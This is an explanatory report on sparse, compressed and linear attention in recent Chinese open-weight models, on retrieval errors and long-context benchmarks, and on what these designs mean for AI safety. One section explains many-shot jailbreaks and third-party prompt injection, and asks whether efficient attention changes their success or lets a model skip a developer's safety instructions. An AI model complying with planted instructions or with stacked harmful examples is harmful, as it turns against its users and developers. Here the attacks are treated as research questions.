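# Long-context failures under sparse and linear attention, and what they mean for AI safety

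## How dense, sparse and linear attention read a long input

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Attention is the part of the network that carries information from the earlier text to the piece the model is predicting. In its standard form, dense attention, every piece can draw directly on every earlier piece. This takes a great deal of computation when the input is a large set of documents, a code repository or the log of an AI agent that has worked for hours. Since 2025 the best-known Chinese developers have replaced some or all of the dense attention in their models with designs that need less computation, collectively called efficient attention.

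All of these designs save money in roughly the same way, by having the model store or look up less of what it has read. It would be surprising if that never hurt performance. A model might lose a clause from page 40 of a contract or mix up two similar passages. It might also become more or less vulnerable to attacks that rely on long inputs. Judging either possibility requires knowing what dense attention does and what each shortcut removes.

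### Tokens, queries, keys and values

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates them. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. Without it, "bank" would mean the same thing in "river bank" as in "bank account", an example from three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026).

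In every layer the network computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the keys work like labels on the earlier tokens, and the values hold the content that a match brings back. For a token at position $t$, with keys of length $d$, the standard formula is

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

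The score $q_t \cdot k_s$ is high when the query of token $t$ matches the key of token $s$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a manageable range. The exponential and the division by the sum form the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values, so the best-matching tokens count most. The sums stop at $t$ because the model writes from left to right and cannot use text that does not exist yet. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head learns to pick out different information.

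Because the weights must add up to 1, giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose one earlier token is relevant and gets a score of 4 (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$), while all the others get a score of 1. With two other tokens in the input, the relevant one receives 91% of the weight. With a thousand others, it receives 2%. A trained head can produce much wider gaps between scores, so the example overstates the problem, but it shows that dense attention isn't guaranteed to find the relevant token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, makes the same point about long context windows: as the number of candidates grows, interference between them can increase and recall of distant material can weaken. Any shortcut should therefore be compared with dense attention's actual, imperfect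 performance.

### What a long input costs

A token's key and value do not change once the model has computed them, and every later token needs them, so the model stores them in the KV cache for the whole conversation. The model uses each query and score only once, then discards it.

The cache can get very large. three.dev works through the case of Llama 1 65B, a dense model that Meta released in 2023. It has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and every key or value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes. One token thus leaves 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers in each layer, which comes to about 2.5 megabytes over all the layers. A million tokens would need 2.5 terabytes, or the memory of more than thirty H100 graphics processors at 80 gigabytes apiece. (The million is hypothetical here, since Llama 1 could handle only far shorter inputs.)

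Computation grows faster still. The first token has one key to compare with, the second has two, and so on, so an input of $n$ tokens requires $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons in every head of every layer. That is about half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work, which is why dense attention is called quadratic. MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, called this growth the "inherent flaw" of full attention when it introduced its M3 model in June 2026. The quadratic growth applies to prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. Once the model starts writing, each new token requires one pass over the cache, so the computation per token grows in proportion to the length.

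Several methods reduce the memory that dense attention needs without restricting what a token can read. FlashAttention (2022) avoids holding the whole table of scores in memory, though the model still makes all the comparisons. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compact summary of each token's keys and values. By three.dev's figures, a million tokens take 320 gigabytes in Llama 2 70B, which uses grouped-query attention, and 68.6 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, which uses MLA.

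A model that uses MLA alone counts as dense, because it still has one cache entry for every token and reads all of them. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains that MLA compresses what the cache stores, while a sparse method changes which stored positions the model reads.

### Select, pool or fold

Sparse attention keeps a cache entry for every token, but each new token reads only some of them. The simplest rule is a sliding window, in which each new token reads only the most recent tokens. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) learns which tokens to read. A small network called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the layer then applies ordinary attention to the k tokens with the highest scores, called the top-k. Raschka gives k as 2,048 in the code that DeepSeek released, which is about 2% of a 100,000-token input and 0.2% of a million-token input. The selected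 tokens can be anywhere in the input, and the indexer selects again for each new token, so a passage it skips now may still be read a sentence later.

Selection reduces how much the model reads more than how much it stores. DeepSeek-V3.2, the company's first major release with DSA, still needs 46.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, and three.dev attributes the improvement over V3 to storing numbers in eight bits. A sparse layer can therefore miss a passage that is still in memory because the indexer did not pick it. Selection may also help the tokens it keeps, since the softmax runs over 2,048 tokens instead of a million and so dilutes a relevant token less than a dense layer would. This benefit is inferred from the formula, and only experiments can show whether it outweighs the harm from missed passages.

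Compressed attention pools neighbouring tokens by merging their keys and values into a single entry that later tokens can read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's next generation of models, describes two kinds of layer that alternate. One kind pools lightly and then uses DSA to select which pooled entries to read. The other pools many more tokens into each entry and reads every entry. Both also let each token read a short window of recent, unpooled tokens, partly because it could not otherwise read its neighbours in its own block. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. Its cache is about 2% of the size that a common dense layout would need.

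Part of the loss happens when those layers store the input. Once a token has left the recent window, they keep it only as part of a mixture with its neighbours. The mixture may preserve the gist of a paragraph but blur a digit that someone later asks about.

Linear attention does not keep a list of entries for past tokens. Instead, each head has a recurrent state, a table of numbers whose size never changes. Every token modifies this state and reads from it by multiplying its query with it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model that uses a linear method called Kimi Delta Attention, describes the modification as a correction. The layer retrieves what the state already holds under the new token's key and writes in only the difference between that and the token's value, while older content decays. The work per token stays constant, so total computation grows in proportion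 to the input's length, which is why the method is called "linear". State space models such as Mamba also use a fixed-size memory but derive it from different mathematics.

A linear layer's state is the same size after a million tokens as after a hundred, so new material eventually has to displace or disturb old material. As a result, Tan and colleagues note, individual past tokens can no longer be retrieved directly. One can check whether a sparse layer selected the right entry, but a linear layer has no separate entries to check.

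This is a serious weakness for any task that depends on exact recall, and it explains why developers rarely build a large model from linear layers alone. Instead, they build hybrid models, which alternate between layers of different types. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, the model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, lists 60 layers in fifteen groups, each with three linear layers followed by one layer of ordinary attention. The fifteen ordinary layers still keep a KV cache, and their computation still grows with the square of the input length, but they make up only a quarter of the layers. Information that has faded from the recurrent states can reach the answer through those fifteen layers, though how often it does has to be measured. Experiments on purely linear models, which are common in research, may therefore exaggerate the failures of the hybrids that people use.

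### Which Chinese models use which

The developers of the main Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) have not settled on one design. Most of the dates and layer layouts below come from Tan and colleagues' inventory of 59 model releases up to 22 September 2026. The rest come from the developers' own pages, which also confirm the attention type of several of the most important models. Those pages include the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), Kimi's K3 announcement, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* release post and MiniMax's M4 presentation.

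| Developer | Model | Released | Attention type | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | Sparse | DSA in all layers |
| DeepSeek | V4 | First half of 2026 | Compressed and sparse | Light pooling with selection, alternating with heavy pooling |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Compressed and sparse | Pooling with selection in 38 of 40 layers, sliding window alone in 2 |
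| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Linear hybrid | 7 linear layers to 1 dense |
| MiniMax | M1 | June 2025 | Linear hybrid | 7 linear layers to 1 dense |
| MiniMax | M2 | October 2025 | Dense | Grouped-query attention |
| MiniMax | M3 | June 2026 | Sparse | 57 sparse layers, 3 dense |
| MiniMax | M4 | December 2026 | Sparse | All 68 layers sparse |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Dense | MLA |
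| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Linear hybrid | 3 linear layers to 1 dense (MLA) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Linear hybrid | 3 linear layers to 1 dense |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Linear hybrid | 3 linear layers to 1 dense |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Linear hybrid | 3 linear layers to 1 dense |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Linear and sparse hybrid | 3 linear layers to 1 sparse |
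| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | Sparse | DeepSeek's DSA |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Sparse | DSA, with some layers reusing another layer's selection |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Linear and sparse hybrid | 34 linear layers, 11 sparse |

Tan and colleagues date MiniMax-M2 to May 2026, but MiniMax released it in October 2025. They date DeepSeek-V4 to June 2026, but a preview came out earlier. Their inventory ends too early to include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released at the start of November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its attention layout may differ from that of earlier Kimi models, since other model families have changed layouts between versions.

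MiniMax switched from a linear hybrid to dense attention and then to sparse attention. Its engineers have partly explained why, and the reasons are relevant to the comparison experiments. Moonshot went straight from dense attention to a linear hybrid within a year. More recently, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash have combined linear layers with sparse ones. Like MiniMax M4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they have no dense layers, so no layer in these four models lets a token read every earlier token directly. The models still keep entries that a later token can look up. Tan and colleagues examined eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026 and found such a lookup path in every one.

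Developers in China have put much effort into these methods, partly for reasons that apply everywhere. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash report explains that AI agents have made workloads increasingly heavy on input, and that storing and moving large caches has become a main cost of running a model. V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes of global cache per token, and its computation per generated token rises by just a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. MiniMax adds a local reason, which is that China has relatively little of the high-bandwidth memory that normally holds the cache. M4 reads only a few blocks of its cache at a time, so MiniMax can leave most of it on ordinary solid-state drives. Savings this large give developers a strong reason to accept a modest loss of accuracy, if there is one.

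Differences between neighbouring models in the table, such as K2 and K3, can't be attributed to the attention mechanism alone, because successive models in a family also differ in size, training data and the training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Tan and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from their inventory for this sort of reason. Isolating the effect of attention requires a matched comparison, in which two models differ only, or almost only, in their attention mechanism.

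### Attacks that work through the input

Much of a language model's usefulness, and some of its vulnerability, comes from how it processes its input. Through in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model that has read twenty customer complaints, each labeled with the right department, can usually assign the twenty-first to the correct department.

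A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving dangerous instructions. The attacker is normally the user. In a many-shot jailbreak, the user fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model comes to comply too through in-context learning. The attack needs a long context, and a window of a million tokens has plenty of room for the examples.

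In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model obeys them as if its user had given them. The victim is usually the user, who may have asked only for a summary. Agents are especially exposed because they read a lot of text that nobody has checked and can act on it.

Both attacks succeed only if the planted text influences the tokens the model writes, and that influence passes through attention. A change in attention may therefore make the attacks more or less effective, but the mechanism alone doesn't show which. An indexer might skip a hostile instruction on page 300, or rate it above everything around it. It might also skip the developer's safety instructions at the top of the context. A recurrent state might let hundreds of harmful examples reinforce one another, or let the early ones fade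 before the request arrives.

Three questions still need to be tested experimentally. Does efficient attention make a model more likely than dense attention does to miss or confuse details in its input, or to invent ones that aren't there? Does it make many-shot jailbreaks more or less effective as the number of examples grows? Does it change how likely a model is to follow an instruction buried deep in a long input, whether an attacker planted it or the user gave it a few hundred thousand tokens earlier?

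## What counts as a retrieval error, and how it is tested

A retrieval error is a failure to use information that is present in the input. The input contains what a correct answer needs, but the answer is wrong or incomplete because that information did not reach it intact. (The term has nothing to do here with search engines that fetch documents for a model, which also go by the name of retrieval.)

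Suppose an AI agent has read a building's maintenance log with several hundred entries. Entry 31 sets the boiler to 1.8 bar and entry 212 lowers it to 1.4 bar. The user asks for the current pressure and who set it. The agent can go wrong in at least five ways:

- *Omission*: it replies that the log gives no pressure.
- *Confusion between similar items*: it gives the pressure of the boiler next door, which the log also covers.
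- *Loss of order*: it finds both readings but takes the older one, 1.8 bar, as current.
- *Failure to combine scattered facts*: entry 212 credits "the on-call technician" and entry 205 names Ortiz as on call that week, but the agent never connects the two.
- *Invention*: it answers 1.6 bar, a number that appears nowhere in the log.

Invention also covers made-up answers to questions about details the log doesn't contain, such as the boiler's serial number. The agent then has nothing to retrieve, but it could tell that the number was missing if it had taken in the whole log.

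These categories overlap in practice. An answer of 1.8 bar might mean that the agent mixed up the order or that it never found entry 212, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

### When a model has the right text and still fails

A model makes a reasoning error when it retrieves the right text but draws the wrong conclusion from it, for instance by subtracting 1.4 from 1.8 and getting 0.6. Reasoning errors can be mistaken for retrieval errors because both produce wrong answers and both become more common as inputs grow.

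In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval separately from problem-solving. Each input began with a problem, continued with thousands of tokens of unrelated essays, and ended with the question. The model had to solve the problem in one run and recite the problem and question in another, where a single wrong character counted as failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

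Du and colleagues then masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the problem and the question. Llama's accuracy on the exam problems still fell by 21 points when 30,000 masked tokens separated the two. This masking resembles a sparse layer with a perfect indexer, since the model attends only to the tokens it needs. Perfect selection might therefore leave some of the harm from length in place, at least in a model trained with dense attention. Du and colleagues link the loss to positional biases that models acquire in training. The two open models they tested are small and old, and the larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With up to 30,000 blank tokens as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks.

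Failure to combine facts is the hardest kind of error to classify. In *NeedleChain*, Moon and Lim (2025) gave models chains of statements such as "B earns twice as much as A" and asked for the last person's salary, which depends on every statement. With 200 statements, or about 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 47.5% of the time when the statements followed the order of the calculation and 1.5% when they came in reverse. When the 200 statements were independent and the question concerned only one, the model scored 99.5%.

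Moon and Lim also sorted the wrong answers. With 50 statements, most were calculation errors, in which the model's working included everyone in the chain but got the sums wrong. As the chains grew longer, more names were missing from the working, which counts as omission. A low score on a task like this therefore reflects a mix of reasoning and retrieval errors, in proportions that change with length.

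### What the main tests require

In single-needle search, a tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), and the model has to report it. The needle might give a codeword, with the question "What is the codeword?" This test detects little besides omission, and it is saturated. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that most current models score above 98%, and it uses harder tests for that reason. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports that all three GPT-4.1 models found the needle at every position in inputs of up to a million tokens. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) suggests that the task is easy partly because the needle is unrelated to the text around it.

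The question also tends to repeat words from the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed this overlap. One needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and recognise the sentence as relevant without any shared words. This should also be a demanding test for an indexer, since one that relied on similar wording would skip the sentence.

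RULER is a suite of mostly synthetic tasks that testers can generate at any length. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses four of its core tasks: needle search, question answering, finding the most common words in a list, and variable tracking. In variable tracking, lines such as "x1 = 100", "x2 = x1" and "x7 = x2" lie far apart, and the model has to name every variable that equals 100. The paper describes the difficulty of such tasks by how hard the necessary information is to locate and how much of it the model must process. A needle can be hard to locate, but the model has only one to process, while counting common words requires nearly the whole input. A method that reads 2,048 tokens at a time is therefore much less suited to counting common words than to finding a needle.

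MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model confuses similar passages or loses track of their order. In OpenAI's version, a long conversation contains two, four or eight identical requests, such as "write a poem about tapirs", each with a different reply. The model must then reproduce, say, the third poem about tapirs. Stories about tapirs and poems about frogs serve as decoys. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that similar material also did more harm on another test, NoLiMa, where passages resembling the question lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number grew. When GPT-4.1 was released, The Decoder reported that the model's MRCR score fell from 80% to around 50% at its full context length. Scores may now be close to the maximum. AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.5% with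 eight requests and 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, though it is the only model with a score on that page.

*CorpusQA* (2026) requires the model to use a whole collection of documents at once. One question is how many companies, across dozens of financial reports, took in more cash from financing than from operations. To get reliable reference answers, Lu, Li and colleagues had three language models extract the figures from each report, kept the figures on which a clear majority of the extractions agreed, and computed the answer from the resulting table with a database query. The model under test sees only the original documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 80% on collections of up to 128,000 tokens and 51% on collections of up to a million. Newer models may do much better.

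The other three tests use more natural questions. AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions on sets of real documents that average about 100,000 tokens. Fiction.liveBench has questions about plot and characters in long stories cut to various lengths. OpenAI's o3 was nearly perfect on it in 2025. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words. Lu and colleagues object that LongBench v2 mostly tests recall and reasoning within a single continuous text.

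| Test | Retrieval errors it can detect | What else can lower or inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-needle search | Omission | Shared words make the needle easier to find |
| RULER | Omission, failure to combine | Counting and tracking mistakes |
| NoLiMa | Omission without shared words | Missing general knowledge, which a short input would also show |
| MRCR | Confusion, loss of order | Miscounting the requests |
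| CorpusQA | Omission, failure to combine | Arithmetic mistakes |
| AA-LCR | Omission, failure to combine | Weak reasoning about the documents |
| Fiction.liveBench | Loss of order, failure to combine | Weak understanding of characters and motives |
| LongBench v2 | Several kinds, mixed together | Guessing among four options |

None of the eight tests measures invention separately. A made-up answer usually scores zero, the same as a blank one, although a user would much rather have the blank. To detect invention, a test has to include questions that the text doesn't answer, or require the model to cite the lines that support each answer. A related test, AbsenceBench, measures whether the model notices that a given piece of text is missing. Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI applications, notes that performance on AbsenceBench also declines as inputs get longer.

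### How good scores hide rare misses

Developers often measure a new attention design by its perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Over $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. In a document of 100,000 tokens, 20 might depend on a fact from much earlier. If the model loses that fact, the probability it gives each of those 20 tokens might fall from 90% to 1%. It would get nearly all of them wrong, yet its perplexity would rise by just 0.09%, from 6.000 to about 6.005. The rise is small because perplexity averages over all the tokens, and most of them depend on the sentence they are in rather than on distant text.

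Average recall can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model finds each fact 99% of the time and a task needs 50 facts. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Real misses may not be independent. If they always occur together, the model finds all 50 facts 99% of the time. If no two ever occur in the same input, it finds all 50 only 50% of the time. Average recall is 99% in all three cases, so a benchmark that reports only the average can't distinguish them.

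Small tests make rare misses even harder to see, and a careless design can distort the result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a trial in which a model found every needle in 25% of tests with four needles and 85% of tests with eight. More needles should not make the task easier, but the software had put more of the eight near the end of the input, where the model found them more easily. With fixed positions, the model passed 30 tests out of 30 at lengths of up to 28,000 tokens. That is reassuring about common failures, but a model that fails one test in 20 would still pass 30 in a row about 21% of the time.

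A model can answer correctly without retrieving all the relevant information. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, required models to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one version of their test, based on NoLiMa, the relevant information was split between two sentences, for example one saying that Stuart is vegan and another that the dish brandade contains fish. GPT-4o cited the first kind of sentence in 71% of cases and the second in 21%. It may have left out the second because it already knew the fact from training, so the gap doesn't prove that it overlooked the sentence. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the second sentence contradicted general knowledge, so that models could not rely on their training. Correct answers with correct citations were generally rarer in that version.

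### Dense models also lose track of long inputs

Dense models become less accurate as inputs grow. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports figures for two small Alibaba models that use dense attention throughout. The table gives their accuracy in percent on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a RULER task in which the answer is in one of many documents.

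| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 |

Both models lost about 15 points on QA-1 between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens. On NoLiMa they scored low even on the shortest inputs, and Qwen3-4B scored close to zero at 32,000 tokens. Larger models do better but still have the problem. Modarressi and colleagues ran 7,540 NoLiMa tests at each length, and Llama 3.3 70B, another dense model, fell from 97.3% on short inputs to 42.7% at 32,000 tokens. A lack of general knowledge can't explain the fall, since the model did so well on short inputs. It did far better at the same lengths when the question shared words with the needle.

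Retrieval depends on position as well as length. Models tend to use information best when it is at the beginning or end of the input and worst when it is in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". A model with dense attention could in principle read the middle just as easily. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* supports the view that the information is often available to the model even when the model fails to use it. Adjusting how Qwen2.5-7B represents position to suit each question raised its NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

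The strongest commercial models do much better. In the two-sentence test by Banerjee and colleagues, which ran to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each cited both kinds of sentence more than 95% of the time. But OpenAI and Google do not publish the attention designs of these models, so the scores can't serve as a baseline for dense attention. That baseline has to come from open-weight models run on the same tests and at the same lengths as the efficient models.

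## How sparse attention can miss or blur a passage

Dense attention always gives a relevant passage some weight, though it may be very little. A sparse layer that selects tokens can reduce that weight to zero by dropping the passage, or make it much larger by keeping the passage and dropping irrelevant tokens. The outcome depends mostly on how well the layer selects, but pooling tokens together can blur the passage even when the selection is right.

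### DeepSeek's indexer

When a layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 processes a token, the indexer first scores every earlier token. It has its own queries and keys, which are smaller than the ones that attention uses. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the score is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(q^{I}_{t,h} \cdot k^{I}_{s}\right).$$

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which keeps a bad match in one head from cancelling a good match in another. The weights $w_{t,h}$, which the layer computes from the current token, set how much each head counts. Suppose three heads have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Token A matches them at −2, 4 and 1, so its score is 0 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Token B matches all three at 1 and scores 1.0. Without the ReLU, A would score only 0.4 and rank below B.

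The index score only determines whether a token is among the top-k. Ordinary attention then weights the selected tokens without using that score. With k at 2,048, the token ranked 2,048th can still get most of the weight, while the token ranked 2,049th gets none.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the attention heads in such a layer share one list of selected tokens. A head that specialises in something unusual, such as matching brackets in code, can therefore read only the tokens on that list.

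### Two kinds of pooling in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 pools tokens before it selects. In the smaller version, V4-Flash, 2 of the 43 layers use only a sliding window, and the other 41 alternate between light and heavy pooling.

The light layers produce one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, the four in its own group and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. The layer pools the indexer's keys in the same way, scores the pooled entries with the formula above, and keeps the top 512. A million tokens make 250,000 entries, so the layer keeps 0.2% of them. The larger V4-Pro keeps 1,024, or 0.4%.

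The heavy layers merge 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap:

$$c^{\text{pool}} = \sum_{j=1}^{128} s_j \odot c_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the vector for token $j$, $s_j$ is a list of positive weights, and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. For each position in the vector, the weights of the 128 tokens add to 1. The result serves as both key and value. A million tokens produce about 7,800 of these entries, and each new token attends to all of them, so the heavy layers need no indexer.

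Both kinds of layer keep the 128 most recent tokens unpooled. At the end of a million-token input, V4-Flash's heavy layers cover the whole text coarsely, while its light layers cover a tiny part of it in more detail.

*DeepSeek-V4* also describes adding a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the attention weights can add up to less than 1. If none of the selected entries is relevant, a head can give them all almost no weight, whereas an ordinary softmax would have to spread a full unit of weight over them.

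### MiniMax's blocks

MiniMax Sparse Attention, the method used in MiniMax-M3, also scores every earlier token, but it selects whole blocks of 128 consecutive tokens. Each block gets the score of its highest-scoring token. The layer keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, and applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens inside them without pooling them. In the models Lai and colleagues tested, the attention heads form four groups, each selecting its own 16 blocks.

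Because selection depends on the best-matching token, a single good match is enough to bring in the text around it. Alibaba uses a different method, Qwen Sparse Attention, in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. According to Tan and colleagues, it averages the indexer's keys over small blocks before scoring them, so a distinctive word's key may be diluted by those of its neighbours. The layer still reads the exact text afterwards, whereas V4 pools both the indexer's keys and the text itself.

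| Model | Unit of selection | Kept for each token | Share of a million-token input | Separate places it can read at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Single token | 2,048 tokens | 0.2% | Up to 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, light layers | Entry for 4 tokens | 512 entries | 0.2% | Up to 512 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, light layers | Entry for 4 tokens | 1,024 entries | 0.4% | Up to 1,024 |
| MiniMax-M3, sparse layers | Block of 128 tokens | 16 blocks | 0.2% | Up to 16 per group of heads |

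### Dilution against selection

A simple calculation shows what is at stake when a layer selects. Suppose that an input contains a relevant passage of 50 tokens. Each of these has an attention score 5 points higher than that of any other token, so the exponential in the softmax gives it $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight. With $N$ other tokens, the passage's share of the weight is

$$\frac{50\,e^5}{50\,e^5 + N}.$$

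| Attention | Other tokens it reads | Weight on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, short input | 1,000 | 88% |
| Dense, long input | 1,000,000 | 0.7% |
| Top-2,048, passage selected | 1,998 | 79% |
| Top-2,048, passage not selected | 2,048 | 0% |

In the long input, dense attention gives the passage only 0.7% of the weight. Selection brings that back up to 79% if the indexer finds the passage, and cuts it to zero if it doesn't. Average weight is a poor measure of reliability here, because an indexer that found the passage only once in a hundred attempts would still give it an average weight of 0.79%, slightly more than dense attention does.

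The calculation assumes a single head, equal scores for all the irrelevant tokens, and an indexer that selects either the whole passage or none of it. The assumption of equal scores overstates the benefit of selection the most. In a real input, some irrelevant tokens score higher than others, and a good indexer keeps the ones that score highest. If the scores of the million other tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the passage scores 5 points above their average, dense attention gives the passage 0.4% of the weight and top-2,048 selection gives it about 13%. Selection still helps a great deal, but the passage no longer gets most of the weight.

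The calculation also exaggerates dilution, because trained heads tend to concentrate on a few tokens. *Kascade* (2025), which presents a method for sparse attention in existing models, reports that the 256 highest-weighted tokens receive 95% of the attention in almost all layers and heads. In such a head, dilution has little effect on dense attention. Sparse attention also omits little that matters if it selects the right tokens, but selecting the wrong ones is as harmful as before.

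### Indexer misses

An indexer can miss a passage partly because it is a much smaller network than the attention it approximates, and partly because it has to be trained indirectly. Training normally adjusts each number in a network slightly in whichever direction improves the predictions. This doesn't work through top-k selection, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selected list, and so the predictions, unchanged.

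Lai and colleagues therefore train the indexer to imitate the attention weights. In a pilot model with about 10 billion parameters, they compared this method with training the indexer only through an extra output added to the layer. The second version did well on short inputs but poorly at long-context retrieval. Both versions selected the same amount of text, so a badly trained indexer can spoil retrieval while performance on short tasks looks normal.

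During an initial warm-up, the indexer learns to imitate attention over the whole input. After that, training compares the indexer with attention only on the blocks the indexer has selected, so training never directly corrects it for leaving out a block. Lai and colleagues report that their indexer stayed well aligned with attention after the warm-up, but it could still miss a rare kind of passage.

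If one indexer misses a passage, the model may still find it. V4-Flash has 21 layers with indexers, and each makes its own selection for every new token. The heavy layers also carry a blurred version of the passage. Some models have less of this redundancy. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad et al., 2026) lists GLM-5.2 with 78 attention layers but only 21 full indexers. If the remaining layers reuse those indexers' selections, as some layers in the later GLM-5.3 do, one miss can affect several layers.

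The beginning of the input seems to be safer than the rest. Lai and colleagues found that their trained indexer gave the first block a high chance of selection in every layer and head, although no rule required it. Many heads also place a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. A developer's instructions may benefit if they fit into the first block of 128 tokens, but longer instructions continue into blocks that must compete for selection. Even the selected tokens may have little influence, because the weight goes mainly to the first token rather than to the instructions' content.

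### Blurring by pooling

Pooling can weaken a match as well as merge the content. Suppose a question gives one token in a group of four a score of 5 and the other three a score of 0. If the layer averages the four keys, the pooled key's score is the average of the four scores, 1.25. After the exponential, the pooled entry gets 3.5 times the weight of an irrelevant entry that scores 0. The token alone would have had 148 times the weight. If the group has 128 tokens and the other 127 score 0, the pooled score is 0.04, and the entry gets 4% more weight than an irrelevant one.

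Pooling weakens the match much less for a longer passage. If 50 of the 128 tokens match the question equally well, the pooled score is about 1.95 and the entry gets 7 times the weight of an irrelevant one.

Averaged keys can also cause the model to select the wrong tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Sparse Attention* that an averaged key generally misrepresents how much attention its tokens would attract. Their method trains a small network to compute better keys for groups of tokens.

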